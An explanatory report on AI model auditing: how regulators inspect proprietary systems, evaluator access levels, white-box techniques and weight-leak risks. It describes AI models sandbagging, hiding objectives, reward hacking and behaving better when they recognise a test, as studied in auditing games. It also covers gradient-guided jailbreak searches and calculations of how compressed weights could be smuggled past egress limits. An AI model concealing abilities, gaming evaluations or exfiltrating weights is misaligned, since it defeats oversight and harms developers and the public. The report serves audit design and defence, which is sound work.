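# How regulators examine proprietary systems they cannot copy, and what this means for access to AI models

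## What is protected, and three ways to examine it

Some products can do serious harm through faults that buyers cannot see, and the details that would reveal those faults are often the maker's most valuable secrets. Governments handle this conflict by appointing examiners who inspect the protected system for the state or a state-approved laboratory and must keep what they learn confidential. Examiners have inspected medicines, banks and gambling machines this way for decades. Developers of advanced AI models now face a similar demand from outside evaluators, who want to study the inside of a model. The developers do not want a copy to leave their control.

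A drug inspector mostly examines a manufacturing process. The packet lists the active ingredient, but not the temperatures, mixing times, purification steps and checks a factory uses to turn raw material into a million identical tablets. The maker fears that a rival will learn those details and save the cost of working them out. Patients worry about contaminated or under-strength tablets, which look exactly like good ones, even to a doctor or pharmacist.

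Bank supervisors examine risk models, the calculations a large bank uses to estimate how much it could lose on its loans and trades. The international Basel standards let some banks, with their supervisor's approval, use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank fears exposing its positions, pricing methods and customers' data because competitors could trade on them. The danger to everyone else is a hidden fault that makes the estimate too low. The bank then holds too little capital, and depositors, other banks or taxpayers may pay when the losses arrive.

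The secret in a gambling machine is the program that decides each play, including its random number generator and payout rules. The manufacturer fears that a rival will copy the game and, more urgently, that a cheat will study the code and learn to predict the next win. Players and the state fear two problems that an evening of watching the machine would not reveal. The machine may pay back less than the rules require, or a programmer may have hidden a sequence of button presses that triggers a jackpot.

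### On-site inspection, accredited laboratory, escrow

Three arrangements let examiners study a system that its owner keeps secret. They differ in who holds the system during the examination, who runs it, and what the examiner may take away.

In an on-site inspection, the system stays where it is and the examiner works at the owner's premises, on the owner's equipment, as drug inspectors and bank supervisors do. Nuclear facilities, which hold far more dangerous secrets, are also inspected this way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a survey of what outside auditors of AI need, Casper, Kolt and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit these facilities.

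An accredited laboratory is a testing body that an accreditation authority has certified as competent and whose results a regulator accepts. Makers of gambling machines send their hardware and code to such laboratories. Escrow is the deposit of a copy with a third party, who may release or use it only under agreed conditions. A familiar example is business software, where a supplier deposits its source code with an agent who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

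| Arrangement | Who holds the system | Who runs it | What the examiner may take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The owner | The owner's staff, or the examiner on the owner's equipment | Notes, findings, and the records or samples that the owner must hand over |
| Accredited laboratory | The laboratory holds a copy | The laboratory, on its own equipment | The laboratory keeps its copy under a duty of secrecy and sends the regulator a report |
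| Escrow | A third party holds a copy | Nobody, until an agreed condition occurs; then whoever the agreement names | Nothing before release; afterwards, whatever the agreement allows |

On-site inspection does not have to create a new copy of the system, but the other two arrangements do, so someone must guard the system in two places. The gambling industry accepts that burden for slot machine programs. Whether an AI developer could accept it depends on what a copy of its model is worth to a thief.

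### What is inside an AI model

The models behind today's chatbots are very long calculations. A model takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, which are set during training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code to run them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

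One unit of such a calculation might take two inputs and compute y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. For the inputs 4 and 1, y = 4, which the unit passes to the next layer. This is an *activation*, an intermediate number that the model computes while it processes an input. A *gradient* measures how a small change in a weight or an input would change the output. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises y from 4 to 4.4, so the gradient of y with respect to w₁ is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Training computes the gradient of an error score with respect to every weight at once, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

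*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new examples. Evaluators use it to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning does not show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed this safety training almost entirely, exposing abilities the models already had.

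Outsiders can have different levels of access to this machinery. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* lets the evaluator see or change some of the internal workings, such as the probability the model gave to each candidate word or a selection of activations. *White-box access* lets the evaluator work with everything inside the model (weights, activations and gradients) and fine-tune it. *Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, records and staff. It is separate from the other three, so an evaluator might be able to read all the internal memos about a model without being able to query it.

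Casper and colleagues also distinguish unrestricted access from "de facto white-box" access, under which evaluators may run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, both kinds of access permit the same tests on the model itself, from gradient-based attacks to the study of internal mechanisms. If they are right, evaluators would learn nothing more by having a copy, and the term "white-box access" can cover both cases. However, their comparison classifies the techniques and does not test them experimentally. They also say that how to design an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once is an open area of research.

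Other papers categorise access differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI, list fine-tuning under grey-box access and count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate information about the model from access to it, and add the time allowed for the work as a third dimension. Because definitions differ, a contract that promises "grey-box access" guarantees little unless it also lists the permitted operations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.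 They also found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

### A stolen model and a stolen recipe

Someone who steals a drug company's manufacturing process has a set of instructions, but to profit from them still needs a factory, suppliers, trained staff and, to sell openly, a regulator's approval. Each takes time and money to get and gives the owner or the authorities a chance to notice the theft.

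A thief can use stolen weights at once. RAND names only two other things the thief would need, which are computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND compares the computing cost with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids the training costs and runs the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

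*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same contrast within AI. A weight file gives its holder a capability they can use immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to a group with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The study does not address pharmaceuticals, but a drug process is know-how, like a training method, so the contrast applies there too.

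Anyone with the file can also duplicate it at almost no cost, and the owner cannot get it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, notes that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A leak has the same effect. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recall.

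In the best-known case, recounted by Hurel and colleagues, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to selected external researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is fair evidence against sending copies to many recipients on trust, but it is weak evidence about arrangements in which the weights stay on the developer's machines, because Meta did not use one.

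A gambling machine's program falls somewhere between the drug process and the weights. A copy of the program file runs immediately on the right hardware. But there are few places to use it, and once a theft is discovered, the manufacturer can replace the program in every machine, which makes the stolen version much less valuable. A model's developer can also release a new version, but the old one still works for anyone who has a copy.

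Weights are in one respect easier to keep secret than know-how, because nobody can memorise terabytes of data. RAND also expects the size of the file to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Know-how is much more compact, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of the most valuable ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas can save a great deal of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An evaluator with outside-the-box access learns this kind of information and remembers it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who review several companies might unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to the next. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit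 from one another.

The older industries' confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules deal with people who have learned something, so they should transfer fairly directly to outside-the-box access. They help less with weights, which need physical or technical barriers to stop the file from leaving, because punishing the person responsible would not bring it back.

### Two questions for any arrangement

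Anyone who designs or judges an arrangement has to ask whether the examiner can do the work that the question requires and whether the protected material can leak. It is easy to satisfy one of these requirements alone. Barring outsiders from a server prevents leaks through them, but it also prevents them from testing anything on it. They could run every test if they were mailed a copy on a hard drive, but that copy could leak.

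Neither question can be answered in general. Black-box access may be enough to find out whether a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model still has an ability that training has suppressed. For that, the evaluator may need to fine-tune the model. "The protected thing" needs to be specified just as precisely, because a room that keeps the weights secure may not protect a training method that somebody explains aloud in it.

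The two requirements also conflict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, observes that, resource constraints aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. In the unit with two inputs, the gradient of y with respect to the first input is 0.5, which is the weight w₁ itself, so an evaluator who is allowed to request that gradient learns the weight without opening the file. Real models have many layers, and no single request reveals so much, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal numbers may allow an outsider to reconstruct weights. Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access because they worry about security and evaluators go without the information they need.

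Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening, can probably break it. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal measures together could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level of common existing practices, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Both groups argue from precedent, and neither tested the safeguards on a model's weights. Review rooms with escorts were designed to protect paper documents.

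Model weights are already at some risk of theft. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta relayed a Financial Times report on 5 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Defences at that level may hold against criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a government. An evaluator on the developer's premises works behind those defences. A laboratory or escrow agent that took a copy of the weights would have to build its own, and a thief could then steal the weights by defeating whichever defences were weaker.

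## Deciding what the evaluator must be able to do

Five techniques let an evaluator do more than question the finished model: reading activations, changing them, using gradients to search for failures, fine-tuning, and comparing versions saved during training. Each requires the developer to permit a different operation, so it makes sense to choose the technique before negotiating access.

### Five techniques and what each one needs

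Evaluators usually read activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and returns a score. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a probe for deception in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. They told models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added true or false statements, and trained the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then applied it to the models' answers in real tests.

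A probe can help show whether a model internally represents something its answer leaves out, such as the fact that the answer is false. To use one, the evaluator needs activations from at least one layer, for inputs the evaluator chooses. Someone reading only the transcript could easily miss that an error is deliberate, because it can look exactly like an honest mistake.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which access to a model's activations would make a negative result more informative. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model panders to its users' political views. Questioning the model may turn up examples, but failing to find any proves little. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the activations, the evaluator would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. In practice, though, an evaluator can only show that the classifiers they tried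 failed.

Some newer reading tools need gradients as well. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2026, shows which words correspond to the activations at an intermediate layer. Building it involves averaging gradients over many positions in a text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The finished lens is a fixed linear map for each layer. A developer could therefore build it once and let evaluators apply it with access only to activations, but the evaluators would then depend on a tool made by the company they were examining.

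*Steering* changes a model's activations while the model is running. Steering tests whether a representation affects behaviour, whereas a probe can show only that the representation exists. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) computed the difference between a model's activations for honest and dishonest responses, then added it at one layer while the model answered new questions.

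Steering could help evaluators deal with *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises a test and may behave better than in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluator Apollo raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who can change activations could try to weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether the good behaviour continues. With black-box access, the evaluator can only try to disguise the test better.

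A gradient-guided search looks for inputs that make a model fail. The evaluator picks a target, such as a high probability that the model will start to comply with a forbidden request, and computes the gradient, which measures how each part of the input affects that target. If a prompt has 20 text fragments and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about two million ways to change a single fragment. A black-box search has to try them one at a time. The gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every change at once. The evaluator then tests the most promising changes and repeats the process.

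Casper and colleagues note that these searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. They also describe latent-space attacks, which alter the model's activations directly and can make some faults easier to find, including backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Ordinary users cannot alter activations, so the evaluator must still find out whether any text has the same effect. Evaluators with only black-box access can partly make up for it by building an attack on a model whose weights are public and trying it on the closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

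Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it does not require the evaluator to see the weights. The developer can train a copy of the model on the evaluator's examples and let the evaluator test the result. OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as an online service when Casper and colleagues wrote. Some experiments also require the evaluator to define a custom loss function, the error score that training reduces.

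A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared and which stage of training produced it, which tests of the finished model cannot. If a model could explain how to make a poison before its safety training and refuses afterwards, the training may have suppressed the ability rather than removed it. Charnock and colleagues count questioning a checkpoint as black-box access, although the developer must have kept the checkpoints and be willing to run them. Evaluators who can also read activations can learn more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts.

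### The case against black-box audits, and two scales of access

When Casper and colleagues published their argument in 2024, outside audits of leading models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. Some in the industry thought black-box audits were enough. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

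Casper and colleagues replied that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Testing can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions it cannot rule out others. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault, and a model's explanation of its answer often does not match how it reached that answer. They argued that white-box techniques would help fill these gaps. They concluded that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

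The paper's case that white-box access permits more techniques is hard to dispute, but in 2024 it was less clear how much those techniques improve an audit. Some of the evidence came from image classifiers, and the paper acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues organised the options into three access levels. Each level includes the ones before it.

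| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, its checkpoints and a version without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | The standing instructions given to the model, topics excluded from training, a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities of output words; change how the model selects words; see the safety filters' responses | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
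| AL3 | Read and change all activations; use gradients; fine-tune with a custom loss function; test the safety filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Actual access has often been more limited. Outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

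The paper's general classification counts reading some activations as grey-box access, but its list for AL2, the grey-box level, omits this. An evaluator who plans to use probes should therefore ask for AL3, or for an AL2 agreement that explicitly includes access to activations.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale the same month in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception (AAL-4). An AL number describes what an evaluator may do, while an AAL number describes how much confidence others can place in the result, so a contract might need to specify both.

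### Experiments on what access buys

Researchers test auditing methods with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four auditing teams found it.

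*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to sending queries through an online interface failed. This is limited evidence for white-box access, because the successful team also had the training data, which might contain clues to the objective that can be found without looking at activations. A comparison with only one black-box team also cannot separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck.

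The UK AI Security Institute's games concerned *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. Taylor and colleagues had a red team prepare five models, two of them sandbaggers, and asked a blue team of three or four people to find the sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. To make the task harder, the red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third harmless model, Yew, was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing.

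In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. The deception probes had given Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the double negatives also raised other models' scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

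The second phase lasted 80 person-hours and allowed fine-tuning. The team trained models on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether their scores on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score did, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because it didn't have time to try this method on the hacking exercises and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. Analysis after the game showed that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

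Fine-tuning also improved some models that were not sandbagging. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method was better at bringing out hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. That may be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do at its best. However, the training example can also teach the model something new. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way, models could win by repeating the moves in the example.

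Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work better on models with passwords than on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and there was only one blue team. The results are good evidence that black-box testing can miss a well-trained sandbagger, but they do not show how often it would.

*AuditBench* used an AI agent as the investigator, so Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat each investigation. They trained each of 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

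With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another made it write the user's next message, and the third set the opening words of its answer. A helper model generated many varied prompts for each tool. All three tools count as black-box, but none is available in an ordinary chat window, so a contract for black-box access should list them.

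White-box tools did worse, raising the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by more than three points. Steering towards honesty was especially misleading. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

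There were exceptions. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label, helped the investigator find one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But setting the opening words of the model's answers and using the helper model's prompts worked in 15 of 16. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often used tools badly even when they produced relevant evidence, so a more capable one might learn more from the same access.

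A white-box tool can also appear useful because it reveals something that the evaluator could have learned by asking the model. To rule this out, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, such as "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70". Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and some gave a false explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and had to predict the others.

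They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let X be a new input and Y the model's decision on it. D is the set of decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, and W the tool's output. With the best possible predictor, adding W can raise accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about the decision beyond what the evaluator already has. If W reveals nothing new, the gain is zero. If I is 0.02, in units based on natural logarithms, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

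When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, tools that used gradients to estimate how much each input mattered raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. The models were tiny and their rules artificial, but Zhong and colleagues argue that this should have made the task easier than a real audit.

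*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an AI auditor found the bias by questioning alone (correlation 0.79). Questioning therefore seems to work best on models that reveal the fault in what they write, which are the models where an evaluator least needs white-box access.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far extra queries and computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks as simulated auditors for three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, and more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. The second was to detect a developer who had swapped in the model's response to a different input, and deeper access was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four language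 models. Opening one hidden layer to the auditor brought most of the benefit, and still deeper access did not always help it detect kinds of lies it had not seen in training.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. This does not directly conflict with the claim by Goyal and colleagues, who varied depth of access, queries and computing power, whereas Charnock and colleagues discussed depth, information and time. A developer that refuses access to activations could reasonably offer more queries instead for a fairness audit, but that would be a poor substitute in an audit meant to detect lying.

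In all of these games, researchers planted the faults, usually with brief fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find because fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results can vary considerably with how the faults are planted.

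### How far evaluators can rely on white-box tools

White-box tools are better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that these tools can demonstrate misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. But he adds that "failure to do so tells us little". An evaluator who finds a suspicious activation can run further tests on it, but if a probe finds nothing, it may have been designed to detect the wrong thing.

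The leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues announced that they were moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

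Developers still find activation probes useful as one defence among several. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. An outside evaluator could likewise treat probes as a source of leads to check by other means.

White-box access may also become more valuable, because much black-box evaluation relies on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques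 could become less effective as AI develops. If models reveal less in what they write, more audits will resemble the cases in *Pando* where explanations were missing or false, and where white-box tools helped by only a few points.

An arrangement designed only for today's best-performing tools could become outdated. It is safer to start with strong black-box access and fine-tuning, and to include a way to add access to activations and gradients later, although this would increase the risk of a leak.

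### The least access for each safety question

How much access an evaluator needs for a reasonable chance of an answer depends on the question. For the questions that need AL3, finding a problem is much stronger evidence than finding none.

| Safety question | Least access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests? | Questions and answers, with safety filters on and off | AL1 |
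| Does it treat two groups differently on average? | Questions and answers, with a generous query limit | AL1 |
| When in training did a behaviour appear? | Questions to saved checkpoints | AL1 |
| Does it have a hidden habit or objective? | Raw text continuation, control over the opening words of answers, and many automated prompts; activations and training data if these find nothing | AL1, then AL3 |
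| What is the most it can do? | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples | AL2 |
| Is it lying in a particular answer? | Activations from at least one layer | AL3, or AL2 with activations added |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? | Permission to read and change activations | AL3 |
| Can a specially constructed input defeat its safeguards? | Gradients, and direct access to the safety filters | AL3 |

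## Working out how weights could leak

Each permission that helps an evaluator study a model may also help someone steal or misuse it. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published a map of these dangers for a taskforce convened by RUSI. Their map is a useful checklist, but the designer of an access arrangement also has to calculate how much data can leave to find out whether it protects the weights.

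### Seven risks, rated by kind of access

The taskforce's categories include accidents as well as attacks.

| Risk | What happens | A case the taskforce cites |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained on its models' outputs |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over trade secrets about AI data centres |
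| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a public model that its creator claimed to have fine-tuned on malware data |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety controls | EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 |
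| Credential compromise | Someone steals an authorised user's login | The theft of access tokens from the Drift chatbot in 2025, which opened Salesforce customers' data |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorised period | A folder of training guidance that an Anthropic contractor left open |

Of these cases, only the LLaMA leak began with a developer giving outside researchers a model. The cases show what can go wrong with AI systems in general, but not how often evaluators cause such problems.

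Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps appreciably, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means "not applicable". The last column covers weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which the taskforce treats as an outcome of the other risks.

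| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accident | Credentials | Persistence | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
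| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Permission to change the model's internals, including fine-tuning, has the most "high" risk ratings. But every kind of access carries some risk, and even just asking the model questions is rated "high" for jailbreaks.

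The ratings came from three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual experts. The 39 people who took part in the workshops or consultations included evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of AI developers, and some reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project, although the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

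This method can show which combinations worry experienced people, but not how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative". They also did not cover government regulators, so a state inspector would need a separate assessment.

The matrix's "reading internals" category is too coarse for protecting weights. It covers weights, architecture and activations together, and its "high" rating for theft reflects the danger that someone copies the weights directly. A developer deciding whether to let an evaluator use a probe on one layer cannot tell from this rating how risky that would be.

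### How long a slow leak would take

*Egress* is the data that leaves the place or computer where an examination happens. A limit on egress caps how much a thief can steal, however ingenious the thief is. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so the file is 1 TB (10¹² bytes). If no more than 10 MB could leave each day, copying out the whole file would take 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 days, or about 274 years. With a limit of 1 GB a day, it would take 1,000 days, a little under three years. An evaluator could still take out a written report under the 10 MB limit, because 10 MB holds more than 1.5 million words of plain text.

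A thief would compress the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief repairs the damage with further training. They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard exam when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. They also suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough for a model with 70 billion weights, but they extrapolated this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. Their estimates assume that each weight starts at 16 bits. The model in this example already uses eight, so its compression factor would be half as large.

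| Daily limit | Uncompressed (1 TB) | 1.15 bits per weight (144 GB) | 0.1 bits per weight (12.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 274 years | 39 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 GB | 2.7 years | 144 days | 13 days |

A slow leak also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected in T days as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of being noticed on any given day. With p = 1% and a limit of 1 GB a day, that chance is about 1 in 23,000 for the uncompressed file. It rises to 24% if the file is compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, and to 88% at 0.1 bits. A limit that looks strict enough for the full file may therefore be far too loose for a compressed one.

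Defenders can use compression too, on the text that evaluators take out. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing anything. When a model first rewrote answers more briefly, they compressed to about 3% of their original size. Compression could let evaluators take out the same transcripts under a tighter limit, but they should avoid the rewriting, since a rewritten answer is poor evidence of what the model wrote.

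At least one developer, Anthropic, already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It announced these "preliminary" controls in May 2025 and expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for its models.

### Why raw activations should stay inside

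Egress limits protect a model only if the results an evaluator needs are much smaller than the model itself, and raw activations are not. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 activations for every token, at two bytes each. One token then yields 16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes, or about 3.3 MB, so a limit of 10 MB a day would let out the activations for three tokens. A million tokens, about 750,000 words, would yield 3.3 TB, which is more than three times the size of the weights, so any limit loose enough to let out those activations would also let out the weights.

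An outsider who sees a model's activations can also work out the weights that produced them. Much of a model consists of steps of the form y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs and W is a table of weights. For example, the unit with two inputs described earlier computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If an outsider sees that the inputs 4 and 1 give 4, and that the inputs 2 and 1 give 3, subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.

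Two observations were enough to find two weights. If x contains n numbers, n independent observations are enough to find the whole table. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the corresponding columns of Y, then Y = WX, and W = YX⁻¹.

For n = 16,384, that could take as little as 25 pages of text. The inputs and outputs of one such step, if both have 16,384 numbers, would fill about 1.1 GB, four times the size of the 268 MB table of weights, so this route does not get round an egress limit. It is still dangerous because the file looks like research data, and an inspector watching for weight files might let it pass. The calculation requires the complete input and output of the same step, so activations from a single point in the model are much safer to release.

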